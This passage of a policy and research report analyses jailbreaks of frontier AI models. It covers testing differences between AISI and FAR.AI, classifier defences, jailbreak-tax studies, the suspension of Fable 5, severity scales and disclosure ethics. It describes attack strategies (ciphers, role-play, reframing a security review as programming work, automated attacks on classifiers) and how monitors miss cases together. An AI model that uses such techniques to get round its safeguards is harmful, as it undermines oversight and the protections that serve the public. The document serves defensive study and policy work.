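AISI found universal jailbreaks for Sol, and FAR.AI did not. Several differences between the tests explain this. One is that FAR.AI used static attacks, which it fixed before the test and did not change in response to the model's answers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said explicitly that this was not the hardest possible test. An adaptive attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt to address it. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one requires a separate search against the live model, which would have been too expensive across so many combinations. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static ones stop making progress.

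AISI also had far more information than an ordinary user, who learns little from a blocked request beyond the fact that it failed. OpenAI gave AISI's testers the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged, so they could see which layer had blocked a request and why. When AISI tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI also removed some guardrails from the models it provided and switched off selected protections, so that the team could attack the others separately.

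The tasks and the timing differed too. FAR.AI sent chat messages with at most a few scripted follow-ups, while some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after the model's launch on 9 July. By then, OpenAI had worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI had reported.

The two results are compatible. GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern: FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its test, while AISI's experts found one after about six hours of work. Outside attackers would probably need longer than AISI did, because they lack its access. It is hard to say how much longer, since no one has published a comparison of the same team working with and without the inside information.

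FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, built from attacks that other developers' products already withstand. If a model fails, its developer could have fixed the weakness with publicly described methods. A model that passes has withstood 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques, so it should stop many opportunistic attackers, but the result is weak evidence that it would stop people who invent techniques or adjust them as they go.

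A fixed test also becomes less informative once developers can train their models on the listed techniques, and FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences change. Results also depend on whether an attack is made in a single message or spread over a conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared the two and found that success rates differed by as much as 55 points, for Gemini 3 Pro, and by about 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A developer who tested only single messages could not have predicted how either model would hold up in a longer conversation.

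### From attacks to defences

Developers have used the results of such attacks to build better safeguards. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. A language model uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, including disguised ones. Anthropic then trains separate classifiers on them to screen the main model's inputs and outputs. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can revise the list and generate new examples.

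Sharma and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, tested it with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%. Blocking most of a fixed set of attacks was not enough to stop people who could keep adjusting theirs. In a public contest that Anthropic held in February 2025, one of a few hundred participants found a universal jailbreak.

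AISI also attacked the classifiers, and Davies says his team worked with Anthropic to fix what it found. One weakness was that the original output classifier assessed answers without access to the request. An answer can look harmless on its own if its meaning depends on an instruction earlier in the conversation. The successor, which Cunningham and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), assesses the request and answer together.

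That takes more computation, so the newer system works in stages. A lightweight classifier screens all conversations and passes only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The system also uses probes that read the main model's internal states, which takes little extra computation because the model produces those states anyway. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system needs a fortieth of the computation required to run their full request-and-answer classifier on everything. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about one request in 2,000. Keeping computation and refusals low also matters for security, because a developer is more likely to leave a safeguard on for every customer if it rarely gets in their way.

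OpenAI added a similar layer to GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer while another model checks it, then either resumes or ends it. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed these defences with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July.

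OpenAI has also automated much of the attacking. Before releasing the GPT-5.6 models, it searched for universal jailbreaks using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 processor for about 80 years. The search used several methods, including reinforcement learning. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. An attacker using it could at first complete 10% of the tasks despite the safeguards, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

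That 0% applies to a single attack, which OpenAI had studied while strengthening its defences. It shows that the repair worked, not how well the safeguards would perform against attacks OpenAI had not seen. AISI's experts kept finding other universal jailbreaks, often within hours, so even a search of this size had left gaps. Automated search is still useful because, unlike a team of experts, it can run continuously after launch, and OpenAI says it will run it that way.

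Attackers can automate their work too. In February 2026 AISI showed that an automated attack can produce universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems.

### From "no jailbreak found" to "safe"

Suppose a developer reports that skilled testers spent 1,000 hours on a product without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, and the average time to find one is $\mu$ hours, the chance of finding none in $t$ hours is $e^{-t/\mu}$. The 95% lower bound on $\mu$ is the value at which this chance is 5%:

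$$e^{-1000/\mu} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu = \frac{1000}{\ln 20} \approx 334$$

The test shows only that people with the same skill and access would probably need more than about 334 hours on average to find a jailbreak. If the true average were 334 hours, 50 such people each working a 40-hour week would have a better than 99% chance of finding one, and only one of them has to succeed if that person is willing to share it.

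The calculation also assumes that the attackers are no better than the testers. Adaptive attackers can learn from each failure and from each other, so their chance of success per hour may rise as they work. The choice of attack strategy matters even in professional tests. In November 2026, AISI published a case study of monitoring systems in which this choice alone could undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

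Developers reply that an attacker has to defeat several layers at once. If each layer $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of harmful cases, and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all of them is

$$P(\text{all layers miss}) = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

Three independent layers of safeguards that each miss 10% of cases would together miss one in 1,000. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

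OpenAI's own figures suggest that some safeguards still miss many of the same cases. On a set of difficult cyber examples, its monitoring system caught 74.9% of cases by checking the request and 79.8% by checking the model's answer. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss about 5% of cases. But the overall detection rate was only 80.6%. If a case counts as caught when either check flags it, both checks missed 19.4% of cases, and checking the request as well as the answer raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point. In biology, the misses overlapped less. Independent checks would both have missed about 1.3% of cases, and the real figure was 5.2%.

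These examples were not attacks on the monitor. The overlap might be worse under attack, because an adaptive attacker looks for requests that every layer misses, such as those in a form none of the classifiers was trained to recognise. The layers should be more independent when they rely on different kinds of evidence, such as the text, the model's internal states and the account's history.

Tests of prompts reveal least about safeguards that rely on account history. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account after repeated suspicious requests, but during AISI's 2025 tests it switched off some of this enforcement so that the testers could keep working. A real attacker who needed hundreds of failed attempts would risk losing access many times, so the hours AISI's testers needed probably understate the difficulty for outsiders. Account enforcement offers less protection against someone who can open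 many accounts, or who develops an attack on another model and waits to use it until it is likely to work.

A failed search supports only the claim that attackers with a given level of skill, access and budget are unlikely to find a universal jailbreak before the next round of testing. To make that claim, a developer has to report who did the testing, what they could see, how long they worked and whether they could adapt their attacks. Anthropic's June 2026 statement that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is more informative alongside FAR.AI's results, although FAR.AI did not use adaptive attacks.

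AISI argues that safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. The delay also depends on other developers. Someone whom Sol refuses can try Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are easier to jailbreak, but switching helps them only if the other model is capable enough for the task and still gives correct answers once jailbroken.

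## How much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker

A jailbreak can succeed and still be of little use to an attacker. The model may perform worse when it answers under a jailbreak, and researchers call the share of performance it loses the jailbreak tax. Even a model that loses no performance may provide no capability gain, because the attacker could get the same help from a search engine or a less guarded model.

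### The jailbreak tax

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly without restrictions and 60% when jailbroken. It has lost 20 of its 80 points, so the tax is 25%. In general,

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the unrestricted model and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is the accuracy of the jailbroken one on the questions it answers. Refusals do not count towards $A_{\text{jail}}$, so the tax reflects how good the answers are and not how often the attack works. An attacker cares about both. If the jailbreak in this example gets an answer only half the time, it yields correct answers to 30% of the questions.

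Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Such a measure had been hard to apply because judging whether weapon instructions would work takes rare expertise, and outside researchers seldom have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by instructing or fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless biology or mathematics questions, then jailbreaking the models. They checked the answers against an answer key and used the original model as the baseline.

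The researchers could not retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way, so they reworded school mathematics problems to mention bombs or drugs. The model's safety training made it refuse most of them. The strange wording might also have made the problems harder, so the researchers wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, varied widely between attacks. On school mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost up to 91% of its accuracy under an attack in which a second language model kept rewriting the request, which would take it from 94% correct to about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced its accuracy very little, as did fine-tuning the refusals away. The refusal training had therefore left the ability intact, and the large losses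 came from particular attacks. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy.

Attacks that got answers equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a published success rate is a poor guide to how useful the answers are. Nikolić and colleagues also compared versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger models lost less accuracy. The loss didn't rise with difficulty either. The rewriting attack removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but it removed even more on school problems.

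The 91% figure may partly reflect damage to the questions. A model that rewrites a request can drop a number or change the problem, and a wrong answer is then no evidence about the other model's ability. Nikolić and colleagues recognised this risk and added a variant in which they instructed the rewriting model not to change the question. An attacker gets a useless answer whether the question was garbled or the model was confused, but the difference matters to an evaluator because a better attack would leave the question intact.

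### Stronger models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic repeated the measurement with newer models and more realistic attacks. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Experienced testers had developed most of the attacks against real safeguards. These testers included outside researchers in Anthropic's reward programme and government testers in the UK and the US. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the request in a code or cipher.

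The five multiple-choice benchmarks together cover biological knowledge and scientific reasoning. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Choosing the best of ten on the test questions themselves inflates each score a little, but the researchers did this for every model, so it probably does not explain the differences between models.

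When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost an average of 7.7%. The loss for Opus ranged from almost nothing to about a quarter, depending on the benchmark. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat an unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks, and on four of them it came within a few points of an unrestricted Opus 4.5. An attacker may therefore do better with a jailbroken leading model than with a slightly older unrestricted one.

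Decoding explains much of the trend, because a model given a request in cipher has to decode it before it can start on the problem. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found that accuracy closely followed success at decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Attacks without ciphers, such as role-play, lowered Haiku's accuracy considerably but lowered every stronger model's by less than 10%. Attacks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.69.

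An attacker also has to get past the classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers.

| Type of attack | Requests that got past the classifier | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's automated attack of February 2026 | 92–100% | under 5% |
| Best attack using text aimed at the classifier | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
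| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |
| Most others | close to none | varied widely |

With most of these attacks, the attacker has to choose between getting through and getting good answers. The exception is the automated attack, which reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Refining it further against the classifier did not make the answers worse. This result gives little evidence that stronger classifiers would force attackers to use methods that severely degrade the model's performance. The attack was tested on only 25 requests, so the rate at which it gets through is uncertain, though clearly high.

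Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks meaningfully reduce a model's capability when they argue that the model is safe. This advice is more credible because it goes against the interest of their employer, Anthropic, whose products would look safer if jailbreaks greatly reduced capability.

### Where the tax persists

Jailbreaks hurt reasoning more than recall. The average loss across all models was 12.0% on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test from the unlearning experiments, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When models write out their reasoning, their accuracy rises by about 1 point on the first test and 25 points on the second. For the three strongest models, ranking the benchmarks by this gain gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the loss from jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern only suggestive,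 because they had just five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance most on tasks that take many steps. In a preliminary test on one such task, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. One possible reason is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. The tax on a single step is only 2%, but the chance of completing the whole task falls from $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ to $0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$, a tax of about 64%. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which would reduce the effect. Zhu and colleagues suggested a similar mechanism but did not test it.

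These results matter most for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. A developer could reasonably expect a clumsy jailbreak to spoil a long hacking attempt, but the evidence does not support expecting this for a biology question that the model can answer from memory.

### Why the two studies disagree about size

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost as much performance when jailbroken as smaller ones, while Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lost less. Both findings can be right, because a larger model may be only slightly more capable. The largest Llama had almost six times as many parameters as the middle one, but without restrictions it scored only a little higher, with 95.1% against 93.9% on school mathematics and 82.8% against 79.2% on the biology questions. Even if more capable models do lose less, the losses of these two would differ little. The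 Claude models probably differed more in capability, since they came from several generations and the strongest could reason at length before answering.

The two studies also used different attacks. Most of those in the later study were ciphers, which more capable models read better. The largest losses in the earlier study came from attacks that rewrote the request, and if the rewriting changes the question, extra ability does not help the model recover the original. The later study also chose the best of ten ways of asking, which gives a strong model more chances to overcome an awkward prompt.

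No one has run both sets of attacks on both families of models, so how much each difference contributed is unknown. The later study is the better guide to current systems because its models are newer and its attacks are closer to those that skilled people use against real products.

### When a jailbreak can replace safeguards-off access

Evaluators who cannot get a helpful-only model and have to measure capability with a jailbreak also need to know the size of the jailbreak tax. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a poor score means that the model lacks the capability or that the jailbreak reduced its performance.

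Suppose a jailbroken model solves 45% of a set of long hacking challenges. If the threshold for concern is 50%, as in METR's template for eight-hour challenges, the model appears to be below it. But if the jailbreak costs 40% on tasks like these, the unrestricted score would be

$$\frac{0.45}{1 - 0.40} = 0.75$$

and the model is well over the threshold. The correction is only as good as the estimate of the tax. An evaluator who had measured a 10% tax on recall questions and applied it here would have arrived at 50%, right on the line.

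A jailbreak is a reasonable substitute for an unrestricted version of a model when it works on nearly every request and the evaluator has shown that it barely lowers the same model's performance on harmless tasks of the same kind. The automated attack on Opus 4.6 meets these conditions for multiple-choice science questions. Nobody has shown that any jailbreak meets them for long tasks, so evaluators need the developer's help with those. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to unrestricted versions for this reason.

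### From retained ability to capability gain

Keeping most of the model's ability is not enough to make a jailbreak dangerous. If an unrestricted model scores $s$ on a dangerous task, a jailbreak has tax $t$, and the best other tool the attacker could use scores $b$, then the jailbreak adds something only if

$$(1 - t)\,s > b$$

With the earlier figures, $s$ is 80% and $t$ is 25%, so the attacker scores 60%. If a freely available model scores 40%, the jailbreak adds 20 percentage points. If the free model scores 65%, the attacker would do better using it, even though the jailbreak worked.

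The comparison leaves out some things that matter to attackers. For example, a jailbroken model might be no more accurate than the alternative but much faster or cheaper. Test scores can also mislead, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested. But the inequality does show where Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026. The government treated a successful jailbreak as a reason to act, while Anthropic argued that $b$ was already as high as anything the jailbreak had produced.

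### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

On the day of Fable's release, Xander Davies announced that his team at AISI had already developed a jailbreak, in a few hours, that got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the team extended it over two more days, and the model then sometimes took several malicious steps with tools. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak.

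The government reacted to a different finding, from researchers at Amazon. They bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding.

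On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The United States had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS.

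Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern, so this account of the government's reasons relies on what officials said elsewhere. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. The news agency ANI reports in *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) that Sacks described the controls as a way to get the jailbreak fixed and urged the company to cooperate so that the government could lift them quickly. Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, supported the action.

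According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the administration also feared that jailbreaks would give the public cyber capabilities that Anthropic itself had called extremely dangerous, and the Amazon report convinced officials that such jailbreaks were close. An executive order of 2 June had called for a clearinghouse to review new models. Some officials accused Anthropic of releasing Fable before that body existed, according to Axios reporting cited in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which notes that the review was supposed to be voluntary.

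Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already publicly known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that if a government demanded perfect resistance to jailbreaks from every developer, new releases would stop altogether. It had aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect the ones that worked.

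More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable was good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took tools away from people defending computer systems.

Anthropic later tested other models on Amazon's examples. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Anthropic also tried the exploit demonstration on eight models, and all of them could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The alternatives matched the jailbroken model, so the capability gain in the inequality was zero.

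Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gave an outside account that supports this. She said she seemed to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes her description of the experiment. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the job as ordinary programming work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts.

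Anthropic's description is more precise than Mowshowitz's conclusion that there was no jailbreak at all. The technique reached one of the probably harmless activities that Fable's classifiers block as a safety margin. Like the biology teacher who rewords her question about vaccines, it got past a restriction the developer had chosen, but it did not reach the activities that the restriction was meant to prevent. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

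The tests on weaker models show that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but they don't show the most that the technique could have produced. Finding that out would require testing it on flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos can find, and code with known or planted flaws is a poor test of that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. Given AISI's progress, the officials' worry about what a better jailbreak might release was reasonable, although AISI's work would have been stronger evidence for it than Amazon's.

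It is a separate question whether the worry justified the order. On 26 June, two weeks after the government acted on the jailbreak, CNAS wrote that its severity was still in dispute. Mowshowitz ridicules the decision, but he still thinks the White House needs the power to have a model taken offline when it has a good reason.

The dispute ended in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model.

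The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's findings are correct, the fix made the product less useful to defenders without depriving attackers of anything valuable. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of ad hoc policymaking.

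### Two scales for severity

In July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities, and reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework yet. Comments are open until 21 December.

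The Forum and Anthropic both score a jailbreak on four axes. Kumari's *Explained*, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, lists the Forum's as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Anthropic's have slightly different names but measure the same things.

| Axis | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero if existing tools do as well. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences. | 0 if existing models or tools do as well. 3 if the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards. |
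| Breadth, or scope | Zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability. Higher if it works on many targets or kinds of attack. | 0 for a single action or target. 3 if it works in two or more unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign. |
| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models. | 0 if an expert has to steer the model. 3 if a novice can set off an automated attack. |
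| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Zero if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Full marks if it is public. | 0 if finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3 if anyone can look it up. |

The first axis, capability gain, concerns hacking expertise, so a jailbreak scores high if its output would help a professional hacker. The third, ease of weaponisation, concerns skill in working with the model, and a technique that needs constant skilled prompting scores low. The same jailbreak can score high on the first axis and low on the third. Anthropic lowers the capability gain score if a technique produces many false leads and only an expert can pick out the real ones, because the attacker still has to judge which leads are real.

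In Anthropic's draft, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary policies and standard security ratings.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used logging program. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would score as serious. The same jailbreak today would add no capability, so its severity would be CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

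Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0 under this rule, based on Anthropic's own findings. The scale therefore supports the position Anthropic had taken in the dispute, which is a reason for outsiders to check the rule. The rule is still sensible in many cases. For example, blocking a model from finding Log4Shell today would inconvenience people who maintain old software and barely slow attackers.

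Adding up the axes also means that a slight gain that is broad, easy and public could score as high as a large gain that is narrow and secret, although the second might do far more damage. Anthropic partly corrects for this by letting assessors raise the level that the total gives, but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists. The Forum's ceiling should prevent the opposite error of giving a high rating to an easy, well-known trick that helps attackers little.

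CNAS proposed a different set of axes before either framework appeared: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" means how dangerous the released content is, and "diffusion" means how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in the other two frameworks, separates jailbreaks that work for one answer from those that keep working through a conversation or a long task in which the model acts by itself. The 40% loss in Zhu and colleagues' agentic test suggests that depth deserves its own score, since a technique that gives excellent single answers may fail over a long attack.

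### What a moving baseline can hide

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry. In its February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Forum added that a capability that is advanced today may later become common in defensive practice. If the baseline never changed, evaluators would eventually rate routine work as dangerous.

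But a moving baseline can also fall behind a real increase in danger, because the alternatives include other companies' models. Let $x_i$ be what an attacker can achieve through developer $i$'s product, using any jailbreak that works on it, and let $b_0$ be what they can achieve without any of these products. The capability gain from that product is

$$G_i = \max\bigl(0,\; x_i - \max(b_0,\; \max_{j \neq i} x_j)\bigr)$$

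Suppose three developers sell equally capable models. On some scale of harm, an attacker can reach 20 without the models, 30 with any model whose safeguards hold, and 80 with any model whose safeguards have failed.

| Safeguards | Reach through A, B and C | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hold | 30, 30, 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's fail | 80, 30, 30 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A's and B's fail | 80, 80, 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
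| All fail | 80, 80, 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's failure scores 50 at first. Once B's safeguards fail too, both score zero, because each developer can point to the other's product. The jailbreaks in the last two rows register no gain, even though an attacker can now do much more harm than at the start. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because each developer can truthfully say that its own product adds nothing, even though the products together account for the whole increase.

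The example is simplified, but some of its conditions already exist. Some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security across the industry depends heavily on the least secure models attackers can access. In explaining the Forum's zero score, Tom's Hardware includes models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives. If such models count, one careless developer could lower the severity of jailbreaks at every other company with a similarly capable model.

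Anthropic's June statement used a stricter comparison, based on what other public models would do without a jailbreak. A company therefore can't excuse its own broken safeguards by pointing to a rival's. The comparison does not help if several companies decide to permit more, since each company's ordinary behaviour is part of the others' baseline. They have a commercial reason to permit more, because broad safeguards annoy paying customers, as many of Fable's users complained. If companies relaxed their safeguards in small steps, each matching what a competitor already allows, every step would score zero.

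The moving baseline is still the right measure for deciding which of two jailbreaks a security team should fix first, because a developer cannot repair another company's product and the team needs to know where its own work will make the most difference. It is unsuitable for judging whether safeguards are improving across the industry, or whether a government should worry about the total capability available to attackers.

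One remedy is to leave jailbroken commercial models out of the baseline and compare only with tools that developers cannot change, such as search engines and open models already downloaded. This would have kept A's score at 50 or higher after B failed, but it would also exaggerate an attacker's gain from A while B's product is available. A less drastic change is to publish two numbers for each jailbreak: its gain over today's alternatives, and the level of harm it makes possible, measured against a baseline with a fixed date and a list of included tools. In the example, the first number would fall back to zero, while the second would still reflect the rise from 30 to 80.

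## The arguments for and against publishing

Someone who finds a jailbreak must decide whether to publish it, which could help developers fix the flaw but also help attackers exploit it. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), the computer security field has long been divided over such decisions. Supporters of full disclosure publish flaws to force companies to act. Supporters of responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, tell the company privately and publish once it has had time to prepare a fix.

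In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as a jailbreak prompt that anyone can copy. A general idea can also be hazardous if a skilled person can work out the details. Even drawing attention to public information can be hazardous, because attackers have many options and benefit from learning which ones worry experts.

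### The case for publication

Supporters of publication often argue that attackers will find the flaw anyway. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and two master's students rebuilt and released one to show that withholding them was futile. *Blind Compliance* (2026) studies a jailbreak that its creator had already publicised, and reprints the text. The paper argues in its ethics statement that jailbreaks already circulate freely, so the study is more likely to help security researchers than to spread the technique.

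Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that attackers differ in ability, and that publication matters most to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. A state's hackers may already know about a jailbreak that a lone criminal could never have found. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because everyone in the field could use that excuse. They suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to decide.

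It also matters when attackers would find the flaw. Suppose they would need 200 days on average to discover a jailbreak, at a steady rate, and the developer can fix it 10 days after a private report. The chance that they find it before the fix is

$$1 - e^{-10/200} \approx 0.05$$

Publishing on the first day would raise the chance that attackers learn of the flaw before it is fixed to nearly 100%. If the developer took 200 days to fix it, the chance of independent discovery would be about 63%, and silence would protect users much less. So the claim that attackers will find the flaw anyway is a good reason to hurry the developer, but it only weakly supports publishing when a fix is days away.

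Another argument for publishing is that it gets flaws fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. But researchers can report a flaw to the company privately, so this argument favours publication only when private reports don't get the flaw fixed.

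Private reports sometimes fail. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express describes a loophole in Claude that was still open weeks after the security company LayerX reported it to Anthropic. Users could get Claude to attack a computer network by lying about their purpose. Publicity might not have closed this loophole either, because a fix could also stop companies from using Claude to test their own defences.

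Regulators, rival developers and hospitals choosing a chatbot also need evidence, because they can't judge a safeguard from its maker's assurances. They usually need test results rather than a working attack. Maple and colleagues publish overall grades, scoring rules and error rates for their jailbreak benchmark, but withhold the prompts, the code and which attacks they used. Authorised auditors can inspect the full records. Other researchers can't check the results themselves and have to trust whoever decides which auditors get access.

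Results can also be hazardous. Maple and colleagues do not publish each model's results for each category of harm, partly because their margins of error are still too wide. For weapons capable of mass casualties, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models. A table showing which models reveal the most about such weapons would help buyers compare them, but it would also help an attacker choose which model to try first.

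The remaining argument for publication is that secrecy lets weak safeguards pass as strong ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Bostrom similarly notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Secrecy also shielded the government's order against Fable 5 from scrutiny, because the public could not see the evidence behind it.

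This is a good argument for publishing that a jailbreak exists, how serious it is and how long the developer took to fix it. It does not require publishing the method if someone independent of the developer can confirm the account. If nobody can, the researcher has a harder choice, because the developer can dismiss a claim made without proof.

### The case for restraint

The case for restraint is strongest for models that people can download, because a published attack keeps working on copies that the developer can't recall or fix. Publishing can't be undone either, so Maple and colleagues judged each release of benchmark material by its worst realistic harm rather than the harm they thought most likely.

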